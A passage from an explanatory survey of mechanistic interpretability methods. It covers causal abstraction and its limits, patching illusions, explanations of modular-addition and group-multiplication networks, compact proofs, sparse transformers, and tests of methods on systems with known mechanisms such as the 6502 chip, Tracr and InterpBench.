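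These counts overstate the problem somewhat. XOR has only four inputs, so there are few activations for an interpretation to fit. The circuit-first criteria are also weaker than level 4, since a circuit passes if it works by itself, whether or not the network fails without it, and no intervention tests the proposed gates. The algorithm-first result is more serious, because it meets the level 5 requirement of an IIA of 1 on every variable. But Méloux and colleagues published the complete results for another network of the same size, in which only 4 of 56 candidate formulas for XOR had a valid mapping. All four are built from "a and b" and "a or b" or their negations, and they form two pairs whose members differ only in which intermediate values are negated. None of them uses "a and not b", so the interventions ruled out the either-way algorithm in that network. They did not determine where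 the gates were, since "a or b", for instance, could be in either of two neurons.

Méloux and colleagues suggest accepting several explanations of the same network if each is good enough for a stated purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations works as long as they agree about the case at hand. But if an engineer wants to remove a behaviour by deleting one neuron, and two explanations place the same gate in different neurons, the engineer has to try both deletions.

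For researchers who want a unique explanation, the team recommends stricter criteria, including a causal reason for every part that an explanation leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single one out in their experiments. They also list six well-known papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one. "A circuit" would be more accurate until somebody has looked for others, especially since researchers have published two different accounts of one small trained network.

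### Alignment maps that do the network's work

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction contains no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without one the relation says almost nothing about a network. According to their theorem, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

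- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable one of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the map as a kind of lookup table. Because no two inputs share the same activations, a layer's activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore put the algorithm's value for that input into one coordinate and keep everything else in the spare ones. After an intervention, the inverse map can convert the new combination of coordinates into any activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, and such activations exist by the third assumption. The alignment is then perfect regardless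 of how the network computes its answers.

The two-neuron XOR network is an exception if it runs the not-both algorithm, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) then produce the same activations. Transformers are less likely to be exceptions. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also included networks that fail at it. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the indirect-object task, in which a model reads text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm being tested determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the name that has occurred only once. With non-linear maps, it aligned perfectly with models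 of every size whose weights were still random. It also aligned, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complicated map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly at every earlier step.

The claim that any algorithm can match any network is stronger than what the team observed. On a simpler task, one of three algorithms stayed at an IIA of about 50% with every map they tried. They believe their non-linear maps were too small for it. When they trained a map for the indirect-object task on some names and tested it on others, the IIA was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that a map learned from examples will work on new ones.

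Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps if they have reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. This advice has some support, because linear maps in the largest Pythia model came close to a perfect alignment only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own performance. But the team could not formally justify preferring linear maps, and these sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. Like a probe's accuracy, an IIA therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network, a test on unfamiliar material and a statement of which maps the researchers allowed.

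### The subspace patching illusion

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a single direction can change a network's output exactly as expected even when the network does not use that direction for the task. They demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

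h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but is causally disconnected, because its outgoing weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Only the third passes x on.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher replaces only the part of the activations that lies along v. For a patch from input x′ into input x, this gives

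h_patched = h(x) + (v·h(x′) − v·h(x)) v

Take v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mixture of the disconnected neuron and the dormant one. Since the dormant neuron is always 0, the difference in the brackets comes entirely from the disconnected neuron and equals (x′ − x)/√2. Multiplying it by v adds (x′ − x)/2 to both neurons:

h_patched = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

The output is then 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. For example, with x = 1 and x′ = 5, the patch changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The output changes because the variation in the disconnected neuron activates the dormant one. This makes the direction v appear to store the number, although the number is stored in the third neuron, which the patch leaves unchanged.

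Real networks have many disconnected dimensions that make this possible. An MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction encoding the order of the names in the indirect-object task. They searched an MLP layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead in logits over the wrong one, and how often it made the model switch to the wrong name, as intended. A reduction of over 100% means that the wrong name was ahead on average.

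| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Switched predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP layer had a large effect on the lead, but patching the whole layer had none of the intended effect. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

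Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, because natural activations nearly always vary partly in disconnected directions. In the copying network, even the third neuron's direction has such a part, since changes of −1 in h₂ and +2 in h₃ cancel out in the output. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and patched 5 into 1, the network output 1.8 rather than 5, so by this test the one neuron that undoubtedly carries the signal would count as an illusion.

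But that figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled to length 1 after its disconnected part is removed. Wu and colleagues did not rescale it, although Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the illusory direction, so the check cannot distinguish it from the faithful one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions. They consider real transformers different because such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

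The two teams also disagree about the GPT-2 results. Wu and colleagues consider 4.2% a failure to find anything, because the model solves the task over 90% of the time and their own alignments in another language model had reached about 85%. They add that the correct name's lead in logits can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example when the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without switching the prediction by itself. In a further experiment on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return the answer from the other input. This objection is convincing, and it applies to any alignment trained and tested on the same few examples. The comparison with the whole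 layer is still easy to run, and if a direction has a strong effect but the component containing it has none, the direction needs further evidence before anyone calls it a feature.

### Searching for circuits and checking them

Researchers can enumerate every candidate circuit only in tiny networks. The XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer has 18 connections, which form 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, subsets. With five neurons per layer, it has 40 connections and about a trillion subsets. Méloux and colleagues had to skip the denser circuits in their larger experiments.

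A large search may still be easy if there is a shortcut. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard the search for circuits is in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Méloux and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such searches are intrinsically hard and that interpretability may have fundamental limits. Hardness results usually concern the worst case, so they don't show whether trained networks are easier to search than arbitrary ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

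In practice, most methods avoid the full search by scoring components one at a time and keeping those with a large effect. This can miss two components that do the same job, because ablating either one changes little while the other still works. A circuit found this way may well reproduce the behaviour, but there is rarely enough evidence to say that it is the smallest or only circuit that does.

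Checking a proposed explanation takes much less computation than finding the best one. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, sets out axioms that an explanation should satisfy to within a small error. One of them, component equivalence, requires each step of the explanation to match the corresponding step of the network. The explanation must also stay accurate when its steps run in sequence, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Another axiom, prefix replaceability, concerns replacing the network's first steps with the explanation's.

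The paper criticises IIA for not comparing internal representations directly. IIA depends only on outputs, which is why the lookup-table maps and the mixed direction in the copying network can score so well. A researcher who followed the axioms would report the error of each step alongside the agreement in outputs. The paper describes its axioms as a minimal set that is necessary but may not always be sufficient, so satisfying them may not rule out other explanations.

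### When two explanations count as the same

The number of rival explanations depends on when two of them count as different. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. For XOR, formulas that differ only in negations of values such as "a or b" should count as one explanation, because any network that computes such a value also computes its negation if we swap the labels 0 and 1. The not-both and either-way algorithms should count as two, because a network can hold p and q in two neurons without containing enough information to recover r and t.

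Sun and Toneva use this principle to assess whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying it. They developed an algorithm to estimate this, tried it on transformers, and derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shared interpretation based on the similarity of the models' representations. Such a method could help a team that has explained a small model in detail judge whether the explanation is likely to apply to a larger one. It cannot show that the original explanation was correct, since two models may share a mechanism that nobody has described.

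## Small networks explained down to their weights

Networks that do modular addition have the best-tested explanations in the field. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 5 modulo 12 is 3. The task suits this research because the mathematics is well understood, researchers can list every input, and the networks are small enough for one person to look at every neuron. Even so, researchers have revised their account of these networks several times since 2023.

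### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add numbers modulo 113. During training it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They argue that the trained network carries out three steps for each of a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, with wₖ = 2πk/113:

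1. The embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle wₖa, which gives it the coordinates cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa). It does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer add the two angles by means of trigonometric identities, such as cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The logit for c is a weighted sum of its scores over all the frequencies.

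A smaller modulus shows why the network needs several frequencies. With modulus 7 there are three frequencies, and the score for each candidate answer c depends only on how far c is from the right answer around the circle.

| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
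| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 3, while each of the six wrong answers scores −0.5. With only the frequency k = 1, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the right answer's lead shrinks from 3.5 to 0.38. Adding the other frequencies restores the lead because each one gives high scores to a different pair of wrong answers. With modulus 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015, so tiny errors in the weights could change the answer. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their network would give a lead of about 2.4 if they all had equal weight.

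### The evidence from one transformer

The first evidence for this algorithm is periodic patterns in the weights. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and for modulus 113 there are 56 frequencies. Only six were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention scores and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as a and b changed.

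The output weights match the third step closely. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, account for almost all of the matrix that converts neuron activations into logits, and the remainder is under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along these directions, the cosines and sines of wₖ(a+b) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP activations. A weighted sum of the five terms cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variation in the logits over all inputs and answers. The account also fits most individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

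Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, which is low when the network gives the right answers high probability. A network that gave all 113 possible answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
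| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency also raised the loss considerably, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. Three of the simplifications improved the network, so they presumably removed noise. These results satisfy both halves of level 4, and the third step is close to level 6 because it follows from the output weights. The second step is weaker because the fitted formulas describe what the MLP neurons output, but not how the neurons compute it from their inputs. This gap makes the explanation a mechanism sketch, although Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm.

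They also used it to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In this network, the change came after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The team measured how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five key frequencies, and how much worse they performed without them. By these measures, the circular algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, shortly before performance on new pairs jumped. The network then lost its memorised answers. However, the team could identify which frequencies to track only from the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a more demanding test by another team, which explained grokking as a competition between a memorising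 and a generalising circuit and correctly predicted two new effects. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this algorithm the clock and reported that very similar networks use a different one, the pizza. Working with modulus 59, they compared a standard transformer with one that has constant attention, meaning its heads always attend equally to both numbers. The clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. A standard transformer can do this through attention, but constant attention can only average the two points.

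The average lies inside the circle. Its distance from the centre is |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)|, and all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the average is on, or which of several pairs of opposite pizza slices it falls into. This takes absolute values instead of products, and ordinary MLP neurons compute absolute values easily. The score for answer c becomes

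|cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| · cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

The extra factor leads to a different prediction. In the example with modulus 7 and all three frequencies, the clock gives the right answer a score of 3 for every pair, while the pizza gives it 3 if a and b are equal and 1.75 otherwise.

Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on a−b in the network with constant attention. When they kept only one circle in its embedding, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. They defined a measure called distance irrelevance, which is 0 if the logit of the right answer depends only on a−b and close to 1 if a−b makes no difference. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for this network and 0.85 for the standard transformer. The pizza method fails when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, where all the slices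 meet. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with intermediate settings, and most of those with circular embeddings fell into one of the two groups. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, met their criterion for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and they left analyzing these networks to later work.

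### How the middle layer computes

The gap in the MLP layer remained until Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained it for pizza networks. Zhong's team had checked what the layer does by running it on every possible input, which describes its behaviour without explaining it. The average of the two points is at half the angle of the sum, so the layer has to double the angle. Yip's team found that each neuron has an input phase φ, which determines where on the circle the neuron is most active, and an output phase, which determines the answers it favours. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. With the factor 2π/59 absorbed into k, and with ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, summing over many such neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

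∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The layer approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose width depends on the neuron's weights and whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase.

In the main network, the rectangles differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues tried to bound this error from the weights alone, without running any inputs, but could guarantee only an upper limit of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. In those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The explanation therefore covers most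 networks of this kind, but not all.

Unexpectedly, the clock formula fitted the logits of the supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula did, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 and 0.86. Most neurons in the layer also carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave raises the score of the right answer where the pizza algorithm's contribution is weakest, so the total looks much more like the clock's. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles with doubled frequencies in the embedding, but concluded that they mattered little for the network's predictions. Fitting the two formulas to a network's complete logits therefore cannot show which algorithm the network uses.

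### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks use versions of the same algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, one can recover a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. For instance, only 10 has remainders 3 and 10. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, but each neuron is still active only when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that are close together on that neuron's circle. McCracken's team call such a group an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different groups, and the right answer is the number that the active neurons' groups have in common.

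The proposal makes predictions that could have failed. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to score the correct answer well above the others, and the number they found in trained networks grew at about that rate. With modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy intact over a wide range of training settings, in networks of up to four layers. In the first layer, the fits used separate waves in a and b, which are simpler than the products that Nanda's team had fitted. McCracken's team acknowledges that it doesn't know how many neurons each frequency requires, or why adding a layer or a trainable embedding makes a network switch from using nearly all frequencies to using a few.

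They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that implement the same search method with different data structures. The comparison is fair as an account of how the network narrows down the answer. But it leaves out the factor |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)|, and we need to know whether that factor is present to tell which sums the network is least confident about.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by several of the same researchers, disputes that networks use the clock at all. The researchers downloaded one clock and one pizza network that Zhong's team had published and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons of one frequency. Clock inputs should form a ring, because the clock has already added the angles at that point, whereas the pizza's averages should fill a disc. Both networks showed a disc, and two dimensions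 captured over 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed much the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their data support a slightly weaker conclusion. Statistical tests still found differences between the two kinds of network, and a few neurons in standard transformers also carried a wave in a+b, as the clock requires. The case against using distance irrelevance to test for the clock is stronger. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues showed that networks without any attention score high on it if they receive the two embeddings side by side, although these networks do not form the clock's ring either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990 for its own networks, which is evidence against the pizza but does not establish the clock. The paper also warns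 against relying on explained variance, because each algorithm's formulas account for 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the other.

The circles, the few key frequencies and the role of the output weights are still part of the explanation after all these revisions. They changed the account of how the network combines the two numbers, which was the step with the least direct evidence in 2023.

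### Scoring explanations by the proofs they allow

The guarantee that Yip's team computed is a compact proof, a kind of proof that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, a program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation lets the verifier prove a minimum close to the true accuracy with little computation.

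Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it is slow. Gross's team studied transformers that output the largest of several numbers. For four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million inputs. If such a network works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a verifier could instead inspect a 64 × 64 table of attention scores and another table for the copying. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy will be low. A verifier can also save time by assuming the worst about parts that nobody has explained, but this makes the guarantee looser. Gross and colleagues tried proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible. They suggest using the tightness of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation is.

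The main obstacle is noise, the small deviations in trained weights that follow no rule. A short proof has to assume that all the deviations push in the wrong direction. If 512 neurons each contribute an error of 0.001 with a random sign, the errors mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.02, but in the worst case it is 0.51. The problem gets worse when errors from one step feed into the next. A loose guarantee is therefore hard to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right about everything except the noise. Yip's team had an explanation of the second kind. Its measured error was at most 5%, but the best bound they could prove was 48%. Gross's team suggest settling for guarantees about typical noise instead of the worst case. Their own networks had one layer and no MLP neurons. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned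 nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have applied the same methods to related tasks, such as modular multiplication in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026). The most instructive disagreement is about rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 of these, and performing two in a row always produces one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

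Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two rearrangements and proposed that they use a generalised version of the clock. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group, so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its MLP layer, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. The trace is largest for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), which is Nanda's formula.

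The evidence was similar to that for modular addition. Traces from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with these traces reduced the loss by 70%. The embedding used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as the two sets of matrices need. Chughtai and colleagues also reported extracting the product matrix from the MLP activations and confirming their account with ablations.

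Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with an identical setup and concluded instead that the weights respond to cosets. For instance, the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place form a coset. If b moves the first object to third place, and a moves whatever is in third place to fifth, then b followed by a moves the first object to fifth. A network can combine rearrangements by using facts like this, without multiplying any matrices. Stander's team also proved that the number of cosets two elements share is correlated with the traces in Chughtai's formula. A network that uses cosets would therefore produce logits similar to those the matrix account predicts, and its weights would be concentrated on the same sets of matrices.

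The fit of the logits therefore did not distinguish the two accounts. Stander and colleagues distinguished them by looking for the disputed step, matrix multiplication, in the network's linear layer. They found no evidence of it, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. The matrix account had passed tests at level 4 of the six levels but had a false step at level 5.

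Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn the coset account into a compact proof. If a neuron has the same value for every member of a coset, a verifier needs to check only one member, which should save a lot of work. But they found that the coset account also had shortcomings, which prevented them from making this argument precise. They proposed a third account, based on structures in the weights that they call ρ-sets. Their verifier uses this account to build an idealised copy of the network and calculates how far the real logits can differ from the copy's. If the right answer leads in the copy by more than that, it must also lead in the real network. This produced meaningful guarantees for most of the networks they trained.

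### Networks trained to have readable circuits

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which the vast majority of weights are exactly zero, then pruned them down to circuits for particular tasks. They argue that other methods find readable circuits by hiding computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may reflect the chosen simplification as well as the model. Sparse models have fewer connections, so there is less computation to hide.

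Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense model that was equally good at predicting text. At any level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Smaller circuits are easier to test part by part, but sparsity makes the model less capable. Increasing the total number of parameters improves this trade-off.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights in one of Gao's models trained on computer code, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed two checks for human interpretability, far more than in the dense models. Interpreting a weight provides only part of an explanation, because the same weight can contribute to many circuits and do something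 different in each.

None of these methods yet gives a comparable explanation of an ordinary large model. Nanda's team needed extensive manual work to explain a network with a single task, and Yip's explanation depends on an integral with an exact solution. Some findings may carry over, since *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes evidence that the language model Llama-3.1-8B reuses one addition mechanism for numbers, months and weekdays. Gao and colleagues also linked a sparse model's activations to those of a dense one so that the sparse model could stand in for it. They hope that a dense model approximates a much larger sparse network whose computations are untangled. An explanation of the stand-in would still need tests on the dense model itself. According to the 2026 follow-up, its methods for single weights should also work on dense models once researchers find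 a readable way to rewrite dense weights.

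## Trials of the methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers who explain an ordinary language model have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. They can test their methods on a system that somebody designed, and compare the resulting explanation with the design. If a method fails to recover the known mechanism, its findings about other systems deserve less weight. Success is weaker evidence than it seems if the designed system is unusually tidy, because the method may find that each part has one clear job only because an engineer arranged the parts that way.

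### Neuroscience methods on a video game processor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Engineers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all its connections, so a simulator could compute the state of its roughly 3,500 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Computer science students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and has an arithmetic unit act on numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording asked whether their analyses would lead to anything like this description.

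Jonas and Kording first disabled one transistor at a time, by fixing it in the "on" state, and checked whether the processor still drew the game's first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors implement simple general functions such as addition, so it would be wrong to call some of these 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". The lesions had real effects, so this is a level 3 result even though that label is false. Jonas and Kording expected that the pattern would not carry over to other games.

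The other analyses also produced results that looked much like findings about brains.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | Physically, there is only one type |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
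| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Use past activity in one region to predict activity in another | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (which holds arithmetic results) on the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Summarise all activity in six components | Some components track the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they say little about how the chip processes information |

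The last result comes closest to success, and it resembles a probe that works. Jonas and Kording could interpret those components because they had 25 known signals to compare them with. Someone without that list would have found regular patterns and had to guess what they meant.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors, and they advise caution about generalising from the chip. Brains are slower and far more parallel, their neurons have many more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. But Jonas and Kording argue that most of the practical differences should have made the chip easier to analyse, since it is deterministic, small and completely accessible.

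The choice of games is a more serious weakness, because starting up a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. Experiments on language models can come closer to isolating one operation, for instance by comparing two prompts that differ in one name. The study therefore gives more reason to distrust correlations, and ablations tested on broad behaviours, than to distrust patching between carefully matched inputs.

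### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (2023), by David Lindner and colleagues, introduced a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a standard transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language designed for computations that transformers can carry out. One such program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "a x x b", the answers are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. A transformer can do this by marking each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, then having an attention head average the marks up to the current position. Researchers can check an explanation of the compiled network against the program.

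Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features overlap. Sun and Toneva add that compiled transformers have only "hard" attention, often contain more layers than the program needs, and have much larger embeddings than usual. A method could succeed on them because of any of these differences and then fail on an ordinary network.

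Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network and trained the network towards three goals:

1. It gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.
2. When the researchers patch a component that stands for a step of the program, the output changes as the program predicts.
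3. When they patch any other component, the output stays the same.

An earlier training method lacked the third goal, and in networks trained that way, components outside the planted circuit often affected the output. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the indirect-object task. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary networks than compiled weights do. In the network that counts "x"s, the KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) between one layer's weights and those of an ordinary network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled version.

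Even in these models, the planted circuit counts as correct only under some tests. The 16 models in the main evaluation passed the second and third tests on all validation inputs. But when Gupta and colleagues set single components to zero, some components outside the circuit mattered a great deal. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, accuracy stayed at 100% in two models but fell to about 63% in another, which sorts its inputs into categories. The drastic ablations may partly explain these results, but Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct.

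They then tried five circuit-finding methods on these models. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) tries removing connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate the effects of patching each connection all at once. A variant with integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between two runs. Subnetwork probing learns which components the network can do without, and another version does the same for connections.

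Gupta and colleagues scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. ACDC did clearly better than the component version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on circuits people had found by hand rated the two about equal. A randomly chosen ACDC score had a 91% chance of beating a randomly chosen score for plain attribution patching, but the difference between ACDC and the integrated-gradients variant of attribution patching was not statistically significant. ACDC also usually found circuits more easily in the compiled transformers than in the trained ones, which supports the worry that compiled transformers are tidier than trained ones.

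Gupta and colleagues regard these small models as a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that fails here will not give faithful results in advanced language models. Their own data cast doubt on this. Plain attribution patching probably did badly because training the models to perfection had made their gradients very small. The same method does well on several ordinary language models, so a failure may also come from a peculiarity of the known system.

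### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

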